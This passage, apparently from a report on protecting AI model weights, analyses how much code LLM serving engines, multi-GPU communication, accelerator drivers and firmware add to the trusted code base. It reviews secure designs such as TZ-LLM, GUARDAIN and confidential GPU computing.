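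In the example, a new request can take the first free place after 100 steps instead of 1,000. The scheduler can also slow serving, because it runs on the CPU and the GPU may have to wait for it. mini-SGLang prepares the next batch while the GPU is working on the current one, a method LMSYS calls overlap scheduling.

### Paging the cache

A batch of 64 only works if the cache has room for 64 conversations. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example model leaves at most 10 for the cache. A model of this size typically has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. Its cache then needs about 328 kilobytes per token, so 10 gigabytes hold about 30,000 tokens.

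A simple engine reserves one contiguous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest conversation it allows. If that limit is 4,096 tokens, only seven requests fit in memory. If the average conversation has 480 tokens, nearly 90% of the reserved space stays empty.

Paging solves this by letting a conversation's cache lie scattered across memory. The engine divides the cache into small blocks of, say, 16 tokens and keeps a list of the free ones. Each request has a table of its blocks in order, and the entry for token t is in

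block = table[⌊t / 16⌋], position = t mod 16

When a request fills its last block, the engine gives it another from the free list. When the request ends, all its blocks return to the list. If no block is free, the scheduler has to pause a request and restore or recompute its cache later. Each request now wastes at most 15 tokens of space, so about 63 average conversations fit instead of seven. Allowing for the time to read both the weights and the cache, the GPU's total throughput rises from about 330 to about 2,600 tokens a second.

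The allocator is short, but paging also changes the attention kernel, which has to look up every block in the table. A wrong number in the table can make the kernel read another user's text, or memory outside the cache.

Some services need neither method. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed batch does nearly as well as a production engine when all requests have the same length. A full engine can even be slower than simpler software. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) used a model with half a billion weights to compress text in batches of 256. vLLM ran at 37% of the speed of Hugging Face's plain Transformers library, and TensorRT-LLM was slower still, because scheduling and passing data between processes took most of the time. This was an unusual job for a tiny model, but a site that processes documents of uniform length could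 probably use a much simpler loop.

### Other ways to raise throughput

Prefix caching keeps the cache of a finished request in case another one begins with the same text. This matters most for coding tools, which send the whole conversation again at every turn. If a session starts with 25,000 tokens and has 20 turns, an engine without prefix caching processes at least 500,000 prompt tokens, while an engine with it processes the first 25,000 once and then only the new text. SGLang stores the shared beginnings in a tree whose branches are the different continuations.

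In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. With a small batch, most of the time goes to reading the weights, so checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one. The guesses can come from a second, smaller model or from repeated phrases in the prompt. One server tested by Zhong and colleagues used repeated phrases and accepted 2.09 to 2.34 tokens per step in a measurement made during its development. The benefit shrinks in large batches, where arithmetic is already nearly the bottleneck.

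A large service can also process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so that long prompts don't delay answers already being generated. Both groups need the weights, and the engine has to send each request's cache from the first group to the second. vLLM supports several external systems for this transfer, all of which add code to the machines that hold the weights. Splitting prompts into chunks reduces the same delay on a single machine.

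### Product features and operation

Much of a full engine's size comes from supporting many uses. Factory's *vLLM*, a machine-generated guide to the code, counts about 290 model implementations. It also lists four kinds of network interface, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and support for chips from several makers. Customers can load adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. They can also ask for structured output, where the engine blocks any token that would break a required format such as JSON. Telemetry code records speed, errors and memory use.

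Serving engines also need operational code to connect their parts. According to Mintlify, even mini-SGLang runs as several processes, which exchange control messages through the ZeroMQ library and send large arrays between GPUs with NCCL. Code that receives such messages is another possible way in for an attacker. Large services also start and stop copies of the engine as demand changes (autoscaling), and may load new weights without a restart, which the reinforcement-learning loops described earlier depend on.

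### Compact engines

The main throughput features need little code. nano-vLLM, which has about 1,200 lines of Python, includes prefix caching, CUDA graphs (which replay a recorded series of GPU operations to save time) and a way to split a model across GPUs, according to daily.dev. On an RTX 4070, a consumer GPU, it generated 1,434 tokens a second with a model of 0.6 billion weights, compared with 1,361 for vLLM. This result is weak evidence about large models because the model tested was so small.

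LMSYS's mini-SGLang has about 5,000 lines of Python. It keeps SGLang's tree of shared prefixes, chunked prompts, overlap scheduling, support for several GPUs and OpenAI-compatible web API. LMSYS found it consistently faster than nano-vLLM on an H200 GPU, with models of 0.6 and 14 billion weights, and attributes the difference to overlap scheduling.

LMSYS also compared it with the full SGLang. Each engine ran a model with 32 billion weights on four H200s and replayed 1,000 requests from a real service. Throughput and delays were almost identical. The developers ran this test themselves, and their published commands turn off shared-prefix caching in both engines. The test therefore covers the basic loop but not the cache, where many coding tools would gain most.

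| Engine | Lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM (April 2026) | about 570,000 | Without tests or CUDA files |
| SGLang (December 2025) | nearly 300,000 | Python only |
| mini-SGLang (December 2025) | about 5,000 | Python only |
| nano-vLLM (2025) | about 1,200 | Python only |

Both small engines still depend on a lot of other people's code. They run on PyTorch, which had 3.3 million lines by Hotz's rough estimate, and take their fastest attention kernels from outside libraries. According to SGLang's instructions, mini-SGLang requires FlashInfer, a separate package of SGLang kernels, and Nvidia's CUDA Toolkit, because the engine compiles some kernels while it runs. All of these libraries belong to group A. Most of what the small engines leave out is support for other models, other chips and extra features.

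### Engines that AI agents write for one model

A lab may be able to build a specialised engine much faster than a few years ago. In *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote engines for a particular model, chip and use. After 60 rounds of changes, one engine matched vLLM's throughput for an 8-billion-weight model on an H100. For a 397-billion-weight model on four AMD accelerators, the agents started with a simple PyTorch program that produced 12.8 tokens a second. The final engine reached 2.33 times the useful throughput of a version of SGLang that the researchers had adapted and tuned. That ratio fell to 1.37 when the agents had the same amount of time to improve SGLang, so part of the original lead came from tuning.

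Zhong and colleagues gave 11 coding models eight hours each to build servers for three small models. The servers had to replay real coding sessions and were scored on the value of the tokens delivered on time per dollar of GPU cost. Of 33 attempts, 13 beat both vLLM and SGLang. The best attempt scored 4.40 on a model where SGLang scored 1.62.

A scheduler of only a few hundred lines can be hard to get right. Eleven attempts failed the final checks, often in the code that manages requests. One scheduler did not start prompts of certain lengths even when the machine was free, and then stalled on a prompt of 315,000 tokens. Another server crashed when the same prefix entered its cache twice, although an isolated test had passed. One successful agent shrank its engine's cache to test it under pressure and found that the engine was using memory it had never initialised.

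These experiments suggest that a lab can replace a general engine with a specialised one without losing speed. They measured speed and correctness, not code length, so they do not show that a specialised engine is short.

### What a secure service could leave out

A service that runs one model on one kind of chip could drop many of these additions and move others to a machine that doesn't hold the model's weights. The numbers in this table are estimates based on the figures above.

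| Addition | What the service could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching and paging | Keep them | Dropping them loses most of the throughput, unless requests are uniform |
| Prefix caching | Keep it for long conversations | Little for short, unrelated requests |
| Speculative decoding | Drop it | Up to about half the speed with few users, less with many |
| Separate machines for prompts | Drop them and cut prompts into chunks | Some delay when long prompts arrive |
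| Other models and adapters | Drop them | None |
| Web interface, tokeniser and most telemetry | Move them to group C | Almost none |
| Structured output | Move most of it to group C | A short wait for each token |
| Autoscaling | Drop it | Idle GPUs when demand is low |
| Live updates | Drop them | A restart for each new version |

Moving the text-handling code to another machine adds little network traffic because tokens are small. At 3,000 tokens a second and four bytes each, the output takes 12 kilobytes a second. Structured output needs more traffic because the outside machine has to send one bit for every token in the vocabulary, marking whether it is allowed, before the sampler can choose the next token. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 16 kilobytes per user per step, or about 50 megabytes a second for 64 users, which an ordinary network can carry.

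The sampler should stay next to the weights. If it moved outside, the machine would have to send out all 128,000 scores for every token instead of one token number. That would make a tight limit on outgoing data impossible, and a thief could also learn more about the weights from the scores than from text.

The scheduler could move too, since it needs only request lengths and block numbers. It would send a few kilobytes before each forward pass, and a round trip on a local network takes perhaps 0.1 milliseconds, less than 1% of the 21-millisecond step. The machine with the weights would have to check every block number and length, because a hostile scheduler could otherwise point a kernel at memory outside the cache. Those checks would take much less code than the scheduler. A hostile scheduler could still mix up users' blocks and show one customer another's text, so this arrangement protects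 the weights better than it protects privacy.

### How many lines serving adds

Serving many users adds about 1,200 to 5,000 lines to a one-user program. The low estimate is the full size of nano-vLLM and the high one is the full size of mini-SGLang, so both include some model code that the one-user program already has. The mini-SGLang total also includes a web interface that could move to group C, but its feature list omits speculative decoding and structured output.

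Including the forward pass and one GPU backend counted earlier, a complete engine for one text-only model would have roughly 9,000 to 32,000 lines, excluding code to split the model across accelerators. The low figure is optimistic because ds4's GPU code was written for one user. Kernels that handle large batches and paged caches would need more code, and matching FlashInfer's speed would take more still. A lab that used PyTorch and FlashInfer instead could write as few as 1,200 lines itself, but it would have to trust millions of lines of other people's code.

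## Serving a model too large for one accelerator

The strongest open models are too large for one GPU, unlike the 70-billion-weight model in the batching examples, so their serving software also has to coordinate several accelerators. How much code this adds depends on how many accelerators the model needs and whether they all fit in one server.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their largest models. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is better documented. Mistral AI released its weights on 29 October 2026, and anyone can download and run it (CNA, *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*). The model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Without the input table and the output layer, 49 billion are active, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral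 Large 4* (2026).

The model is well behind the frontier, scoring 26 points on one independent index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best closed models may be much larger, and some open ones are. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active.

### How many accelerators the weights need

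At 8 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. Mistral also offers a 4-bit version, which takes up about 610 gigabytes according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. The table gives the smallest number of Nvidia GPUs that could hold each version with nothing else in memory.

| Version | Size | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B200 (about 180 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
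| 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 27 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 bits | about 610 GB | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A standard GPU server holds eight GPUs, so at 8 bits the model needs two servers of H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, but only one server of any later GPU type.

The set-ups that developers recommend also fit in one server. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). SGLang's documentation recommends eight B300s for the standard version, and every example in Mistral's description of the model uses eight GPUs, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. The previous model in the series had 675 billion weights, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* says its 8-bit version can run on one server of eight H200s.

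Eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 78 for the KV cache and everything else. If the cache took 328 kilobytes per token, as in the 70-billion-weight example, 78 gigabytes would hold about 238,000 tokens, but Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million in a single conversation. Newer kinds of attention need far less cache, but the server's memory would still be nearly full before it handled any requests.

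### Three ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism gives every GPU a slice of every matrix. In the feed-forward step, each GPU holds some of the rows of W₁ and W₃, so it can compute its own part of the intermediate list h without help. It also holds the matching columns of W₂. The full result is a sum with one term from each of the N GPUs:

W₂h = W₂⁽¹⁾h⁽¹⁾ + W₂⁽²⁾h⁽²⁾ + … + W₂⁽ᴺ⁾h⁽ᴺ⁾

Each term is a list as long as the final answer, so the GPUs have to add up their lists, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next layer can begin. Attention works similarly, with each GPU taking some of the heads, so a layer needs two all-reduces. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 61 layers and passes lists of 7,168 numbers between them. At two bytes per number, each token needs 122 all-reduces of about 14 kilobytes.

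Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or server a run of consecutive layers. Each one sends only its last layer's output to the next, which takes very little communication. This doesn't process a single token any faster, because only one GPU or server works on it at a time. To keep two of them busy, the engine has to alternate between two batches.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus one that all tokens share. With eight GPUs, each can hold 16 whole experts. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each GPU runs attention for its own share of the users and then sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses. Those GPUs then send the results back. This exchange, called all-to-all, is more complicated than an all-reduce because the amount of data sent between any two GPUs depends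 on the text. The code has to count tokens, work out where each one goes and handle cases where too many go to the same expert.

Inside one server, a small engine can avoid the all-to-all because the experts' combined output is a weighted sum. After the previous all-reduce, every GPU has the layer's input for every token. Each GPU can compute the terms for its own experts, and another all-reduce adds them up. GPUs whose experts receive few tokens will sometimes wait for the others, but the whole model needs only one kind of communication operation, and its size is fixed.

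### An all-reduce by hand

Suppose devices A, B, C and D each hold a list of four numbers, and each must end up with the sum of the four lists. The devices form a ring in which A sends to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. In step 1, A sends its first number, B its second, C its third and D its fourth. Each device adds the number it receives to its own number in the same position. In steps 2 and 3, each device passes on the total it has just updated.

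| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 2, 5 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 6, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 8, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 5 |
| After step 2 | 1, 2, 6, 9 | 6, 6, 7, 17 | 8, 8, 1, 3 | 4, 9, 3, 5 |
| After step 3 | 1, 11, 6, 9 | 6, 6, 13, 17 | 8, 8, 1, 20 | 12, 9, 3, 5 |
| After step 6 | 12, 11, 13, 20 | 12, 11, 13, 20 | 12, 11, 13, 20 | 12, 11, 13, 20 |

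After step 3, every position has a finished sum on exactly one device: 12 on D, 11 on A, 13 on B and 20 on C. In three more steps, the devices pass these sums round the ring, and each device overwrites its old numbers instead of adding to them.

Each device has sent six numbers to combine lists of four. In general, N devices take 2(N − 1) steps and send 1/N of the list each time, so with a list of S bytes each device sends

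2(N − 1)/N · S

For eight GPUs this is 1.75S, and it stays below 2S for any number of devices. The ring is therefore efficient for long lists, but it needs 14 steps for eight GPUs, and each step adds its own delay.

A simpler method works for short lists. Each GPU reads the other seven lists directly and adds up all eight itself. It receives 7S bytes instead of 1.75S, but in one step. With 14-kilobyte lists, each GPU receives only about 100 kilobytes in total, so the extra data is trivial.

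### Links inside a server and between servers

Inside a server, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU read another's memory directly. An H200 can send about 450 gigabytes a second this way. Between servers, data usually goes through a network card, typically one per GPU, at about 50 gigabytes a second. Communication through these cards involves RDMA and accounts for most of NCCL's complexity.

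In tensor parallelism, the delay of each exchange often matters more than the link's bandwidth. With one user, eight H200s could read DeepSeek-V3's 49 gigabytes of active weights in about 1.3 milliseconds. If each of the model's 122 all-reduces took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.2 milliseconds and almost double the time per token. At 30 microseconds each, a plausible delay over a network, they would add 3.7 milliseconds. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism within a single server.

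A model that needs two servers can be split between them as a pipeline. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions and a batch of 64 users, the first server sends the second 0.9 megabytes per forward pass. An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could carry that in less than a millisecond, without RDMA. The receiving program already knows the size of the block of numbers, so it has almost nothing to parse, but serving would also depend on the operating system's network code. A lab with only H100s could serve Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits this way.

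So an open model like this one is rarely so large that it must be split across servers. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 2.3 trillion weights at 8 bits or 4 trillion at 4.5 bits, before setting aside any for the cache. Even Kimi K3, whose published file is 1.56 terabytes, fits. A closed model could be too large, but only if it were bigger than any of these.

Throughput is a stronger reason to use more servers. At 328 kilobytes of cache per token, the 78 gigabytes left on eight H200s hold only nine conversations of 25,000 tokens. Adding a second server of H200s that shares the same copy of the weights raises that to 147, because all its memory can go to the cache. But one server of eight B300s holds 153, so a lab can get most of this benefit by buying newer GPUs instead of connecting older ones.

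Mixtures of experts also need large batches to use their hardware well. Mistral Large 4's totals imply about 8 billion weights per expert, added up over all layers, and about 20 billion in the parts that every token uses. If tokens choose experts evenly and independently, a batch of B tokens uses this share of the experts in each layer:

1 − (1 − 4/128)ᴮ

For 64 users that is 87%, so the GPUs read about 920 gigabytes per forward pass, almost 19 times as much as for one user. Beyond that point, extra users add little time to each pass until the GPUs run out of arithmetic capacity or cache memory. Operators of large services therefore want thousands of users in a batch.

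### What large deployments use

DeepSeek's service for its V3 and R1 models is one of the best documented. It ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 80 gigabytes of memory. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek read prompts on groups of 32 GPUs in four servers and generated answers on groups of 144 GPUs in 18 servers. Each GPU in the larger groups held only two of the model's specialised experts and a copy of the shared one. Each of these groups therefore had room for 288 specialised experts, enough for the original 256 and 32 duplicates.

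At 8 bits, the model's 671 billion weights would fit on nine such GPUs, so a group of 144 has 16 times as many as it needs to hold them. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, gives higher throughput and lower latency as the reasons for spreading experts across servers.

*Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) models a similar service with 2,048 requests in total and 144 GPUs, divided into four groups of 36, two of 72 or a single group. Larger groups generated answers faster. DeepSeek sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, so an expert gets about 16 tokens per forward pass in a group of 36 and 64 in a group of 144. Each time a GPU reads an expert's weights in the larger group, it therefore uses them for four times as many tokens. Prompt processing generally worked better with smaller groups, because it already has plenty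 of tokens and loses more time to communication.

Newer hardware can connect large groups of GPUs without ordinary network cards. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 machines, all connected by NVLink. *ISER-MoE* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits on one such rack, using 40 to 56 GPUs to serve 388 to 2,626 simultaneous requests. The engine, TensorRT-LLM, processed prompts on groups of eight GPUs and generated answers on a group of 16 or 32. At 4 bits, four of these GPUs could probably hold one copy of the model's 1.6 trillion weights.

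A rack is less isolated than a single server, though, because it runs 18 operating systems, and an intruder on one machine may be able to read memory that the others have opened to it over NVLink. Each machine has four GPUs, so a model that needs more than four must span several machines. SGLang's documentation lists four GPUs for the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 on this hardware, so that version fits in one machine.

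A lab could leave out some of the code in these deployments and lose little performance, such as the code that copies popular experts to idle GPUs while the service runs. In *ISER-MoE*'s tests, this copying raised output per GPU by 1.4% to 1.9% and cut the 90th-percentile delay by 3% to 4%. Those figures compare the best run of each version, so the true gain could be smaller.

A lab could give up large groups altogether and serve any number of users with separate servers, each with a full copy of the model and no link to the others. This would cost more because it would need more GPUs for the same traffic, but there is no good measurement of how much more. Every server would also be a place where a thief could find all the weights. The advantage is that no server would need to give another access to its memory.

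### A fixed all-reduce in a few hundred lines

NCCL supports many operations, any number of machines and several kinds of network, but an engine for eight identical GPUs in one server needs only one operation on lists of known size. vLLM has a special kernel for this case because NCCL is slow for small lists. The kernel takes several hundred lines of CUDA, plus a few hundred lines of Python to set it up and decide when to use it. It handles up to eight GPUs and lists of up to 8 megabytes, and vLLM uses NCCL for anything larger.

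A minimal version would work like this:

1. At start-up, each GPU reserves a buffer, and the program gives the other seven GPUs access to it.
2. When a GPU finishes its part of a layer, it writes its list into its own buffer and sets a flag in the memory of each of the others.
3. It waits until all seven flags from the other GPUs have arrived.
4. It reads the eight lists and adds them up, always in the same order, so that every GPU gets exactly the same rounding.
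5. It sets a second flag to show that it has finished reading. No GPU reuses its buffer until all the others have done this.

The addition takes a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in the flags, because a GPU's writes can become visible to other GPUs out of program order. If a flag arrives before the data, the receiver adds old numbers and the model gives a slightly wrong answer without crashing. A developer can test for this by comparing millions of results with NCCL's on a machine that holds no secret weights.

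Longer prompts produce longer lists. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, a chunk of 2,048 prompt tokens produces a 29-megabyte list. The engine could process 512 tokens at a time, which would reduce the list to 7 megabytes, or it could add a second kernel in which each GPU sums one eighth of the list and shares the result.

A reasonable estimate for the kernel, set-up and error handling is 300 to 1,000 lines. The counts for nano-vLLM and mini-SGLang, which can both split a model across GPUs, already include the code that slices the matrices. A complete engine would therefore grow only from about 9,000–32,000 lines to 9,300–33,000. The driver still has to give the GPUs access to each other's memory, and servers of this kind also run Nvidia's software to configure the NVLink switches.

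### Running without accelerators

A lab can avoid accelerators altogether if it accepts a much slower service. A large server processor has twelve memory channels, enough for 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, and can in theory read about 600 gigabytes a second. At a more realistic 500, the time to read Mistral Large 4's active weights at 8 bits is

49 GB ÷ 500 GB/s ≈ 0.1 s

That allows about 10 tokens a second for one user, somewhat faster than most people read. The output layer and the cache reduce the speed a little. With 25,000 tokens of context, each taking 328 kilobytes of cache, the processor reads another 8 gigabytes for every token it generates, and the speed falls to between 8 and 9 tokens a second. The 4-bit version could reach about 17 in short conversations.

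Reading the prompt is a bigger problem, because its speed is limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. Each token takes about 98 billion operations, so a prompt of 25,000 tokens takes about 2.5 quadrillion. A processor doing 10 trillion a second would take about four minutes to produce the first word. Prefix caching would limit most of that wait to the start of a conversation.

Batching helps a processor much less than it helps GPUs. For 64 users, the processor would have to read 920 gigabytes per forward pass, which takes 1.8 seconds, so each user would get about one token every two seconds and the server would produce about 35 tokens a second in total. Eight H200s read memory about 77 times as fast, so a company with millions of customers could not realistically use processors alone. A few analysts who need a highly protected model might manage with one or two such servers. A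 server running all day for one user at a time would produce about 860,000 tokens, or roughly 650,000 words.

The software is much smaller because there is no accelerator driver, accelerator firmware or communication library to trust, and the whole model sits in one machine's memory. For one user, the engine needs the 2,000 to 22,000 lines counted earlier for a forward pass on an ordinary processor. colibrì already runs models of this size on such a processor, though more slowly because it reads experts from disk. The operating system and the server's own firmware would still be in group A.

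## How much of the driver, firmware and host must be trusted

Even the smallest engine reaches the accelerator through a driver and the chip's firmware. A lab has to trust this code too, and most of it comes from the chip's maker.

### What a driver does

A single matrix multiplication shows the driver's main jobs. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, use this example for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre accelerator of the kind called a neural processing unit (NPU). On most accelerators, the work goes roughly like this:

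1. At start-up, the driver loads firmware into the chip and sets its power and clock speed.
2. The program asks for memory to hold two matrices, their product and some working space. The driver reserves it and fills in page tables, which translate the program's addresses into physical ones and determine what memory the chip can reach.
3. The driver copies the matrices and the compiled kernel into the chip's memory.
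4. It adds a task to a command queue, with the addresses of the kernel, its inputs and its working space.
5. The chip runs the task and sends an interrupt when it has finished. Another task copies the product back.

The driver doesn't need to interpret the model's weights, but an attacker who controls it can easily steal them. A false page-table entry can give another device access to the weights, and one extra task in the queue can copy them to the host's memory.

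### How large the drivers are

NVIDIA's Linux driver has five kernel modules, according to the company's notes on the package. NVIDIA open-sourced them in May 2022, and *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, a blog post, gives their size as over 935,000 lines. Some of that code handles displays, which a server doesn't need. Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* (2026) gives 5.2 million lines, without comments and blank lines, for AMD's driver in Linux 7.0, which is the largest driver in the kernel.

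Much of the growth in AMD's driver since 2023 came from automatically generated files that describe each GPU model, so the driver isn't necessarily five times as complex. They are mostly lists of names and numbers, and a server with one type of GPU needs only a few of the files.

Nvidia's count also leaves out the firmware and the CUDA library, which runs in the engine's process. Both come only as binaries, so outsiders cannot count their lines. The firmware does much of the driver's work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe a processor on the GPU that handles initialisation and manages resources. They decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to it.

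The high estimate for a complete engine is 33,000 lines. The open part of Nvidia's driver alone is 28 times as long, and AMD's is more than 150 times as long. A driver for one chip could probably be far shorter, since tinygrad includes its own AMD driver and had fewer than 19,000 lines in total in December 2025.

### A driver that only submits work

One way to shrink the trusted part of the driver is to include only the code that handles the model's data. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, EuroSys, 2026) did this for a small Arm computer. The aim was to stop a phone's owner or a malicious app from stealing a company's model. Arm's TrustZone hardware divides a device into a normal side, which runs Linux, and a secure side, which has its own small operating system and memory that Linux cannot read.

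The secure operating system has 17,000 lines. The ordinary NPU driver, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has over 60,000, so moving it to the secure side would have more than quadrupled the code there. Wang and colleagues instead left power management and scheduling in Linux and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines. The two drivers cooperate on each job:

1. The inference program, a modified llama.cpp, prepares a job in protected memory. The secure driver gives Linux an empty "shadow job" to put in its queue.
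2. When the shadow job's turn comes, Linux hands the NPU to the secure driver.
3. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish and only then lets the NPU read protected memory.
4. It checks that the real job is genuine, has not run before and is next in order. It then runs the job, withdraws the NPU's access and hands the NPU back.

The order in step 3 matters. If the NPU got access to protected memory too early, a job that Linux had already started could copy the weights out.

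Linux also reserves memory, reads the encrypted model file and schedules threads for the secure side. A hostile Linux could return false results for any of these requests, so the secure side checks the results. For example, it verifies the file's contents with checksums and confirms that each new block of memory directly follows the last. The changes to the secure operating system took only 112 lines.

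Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights:

| Compared with | Time to first token | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|
| A plain secure version | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected version that also loads the model for each request | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

The large gains in the first row come mainly from using the NPU and from loading later layers while computing earlier ones. The plain secure version used only the CPU and loaded the whole model before it started each answer. Splitting the driver also saves some time, because a full driver on each side would need 32 milliseconds to restart whenever the NPU changed sides. The second row is a better measure of the protection's overhead.

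The inference program, llama.cpp, is now probably the largest piece of trusted code. Its whole source package had about 350,000 lines in mid-2025. The secure side also includes OpenSSL, a general cryptography library, to decrypt the weights. A lab could replace both with code that supports only one model and one cipher.

It is less clear how well this would work on a data-centre GPU. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's open NPU driver and concluded that they could extract a similar small driver from it. Nvidia's GPUs depend more on closed firmware for their setup. AMD's and Intel's server processors have no TrustZone, so a protected virtual machine would have to take its place. Several GPUs in one server would also need code to share memory, so 1,000 lines is probably too few.

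### An accelerator that shuts out the host

A more radical approach is to trust no code on the host at all. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, develop the Ascend-CC design further and test it by modifying the firmware of an Ascend 910A. It works like this:

1. The chip attests to its identity and firmware version, and agrees on an encryption key with the model's owner.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights and kernels into the chip's memory and fills the task queue.
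3. When the host gives the command to run, the firmware removes the host's access to that memory and to the queue.
4. The firmware checks the tasks and kernels, and then decrypts the weights in place.
5. The chip runs the model and encrypts the output. Only then can the host read the output.

The check in step 4 is necessary because the host builds the queue and could add a task that copies weights into the output. The owner therefore computes an authentication code for each kernel and another for the whole sequence. The firmware does not run the model if a kernel is wrong, missing or out of order. It also rejects an output area that overlaps the weights and turns off debugging commands.

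This moves the driver, PyTorch, the hypervisor and the host's operating system to group C. The model's kernels stay in group A because the design does not protect against a faulty kernel that copies weights into the output.

The overhead was below 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. A model with 125 million weights ran 16% slower on a 50-token input but less than 1% slower on 2,000 tokens. The design also supports training, and it slowed the training of a language model with 162 million weights by 0.16%.

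Dhar and colleagues added only about 2,000 lines, but the trusted code base is much larger. The chip's control processor boots a small version of Linux, and the firmware also includes the memory manager and the task scheduler. So the design removes the host's operating system from group A but still relies on one inside the chip. Other labs could not easily copy the experiment, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Dhar and colleagues work at Huawei or did at the time.

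The prototype also protects only one chip, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Chips that share a model would have to encrypt everything they send each other. The links between these chips carry 60 gigabytes a second, but each chip's processors can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, and only about 1.6 for large blocks. A frontier model would therefore need chips with dedicated encryption hardware.

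Thiergart and colleagues describe Ascend-CC as promising. Their draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory and that encrypt the links between accelerators. They want labs to ask chip makers for these features while a new chip is still being designed.

### Why Nvidia's version still needs the processor

Nvidia's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, blocks the host from accessing part of the GPU's memory. But the driver still runs on the server's main processor, where it supplies the GPU's firmware, sets up encryption keys with the GPU and submits the work. The program's data is also unencrypted on that processor before it goes to the GPU. If all this ran under an ordinary operating system, an intruder in that system could take the keys or the data.

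For confidential computing on its GPUs, Nvidia requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as the supported technologies. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. They then exchange encrypted data through a buffer that the host can see.

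This takes the host's operating system and hypervisor out of group A. But the virtual machine adds its own operating system to the group, along with Nvidia's full driver and the CUDA library. The confidential mode by itself doesn't make the driver smaller. The security of the weights also depends on the processor's isolation, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions.

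In their own tests on an H100, Gu and colleagues read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host controls the GPU. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. Confidential mode still left 1,042 locations readable, mostly with no public explanation of what they do. The driver's commands to the firmware were encrypted, but much of the information around them was not, and a hostile host could change that information to repeat, drop or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues do not report that this exposes weights, but they couldn't assess the path that CUDA programs use because its code is closed.

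### A chip with one model built in

A manufacturer could also build the weights into a chip's circuits. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses this as a way to make chips that can run only particular models. It could also help keep the weights secret, because attackers cannot use a software flaw to read them out if the circuits provide no way to do so.

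Software would still have to receive requests, turn text into tokens and schedule the work. If the chip chose each token itself and returned only that, all this code could belong to group C. Any firmware on the chip would still need an audit, and so would the test circuits that manufacturers use to find defects, because those circuits might offer another way to read the weights.

The main loss is flexibility. Gloria Z points out that each model would need its own manufacturing process, which fits badly with frequent releases. Such a chip also could not train its model, because the weights are fixed. Size is another obstacle. At 4 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 has about 4.2 trillion bits. If each bit took one transistor, the weights alone would fill about 20 chips as large as Nvidia's B200, which has 208 billion transistors.

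Building the weights into the chip would also create new ways to steal them. The chip's design files would contain the whole model, so the lab would have to share the model with the manufacturer. A stolen chip would be a working copy of its part of the model, and the lab could not disable it by withholding a key.

### Firmware and physical access

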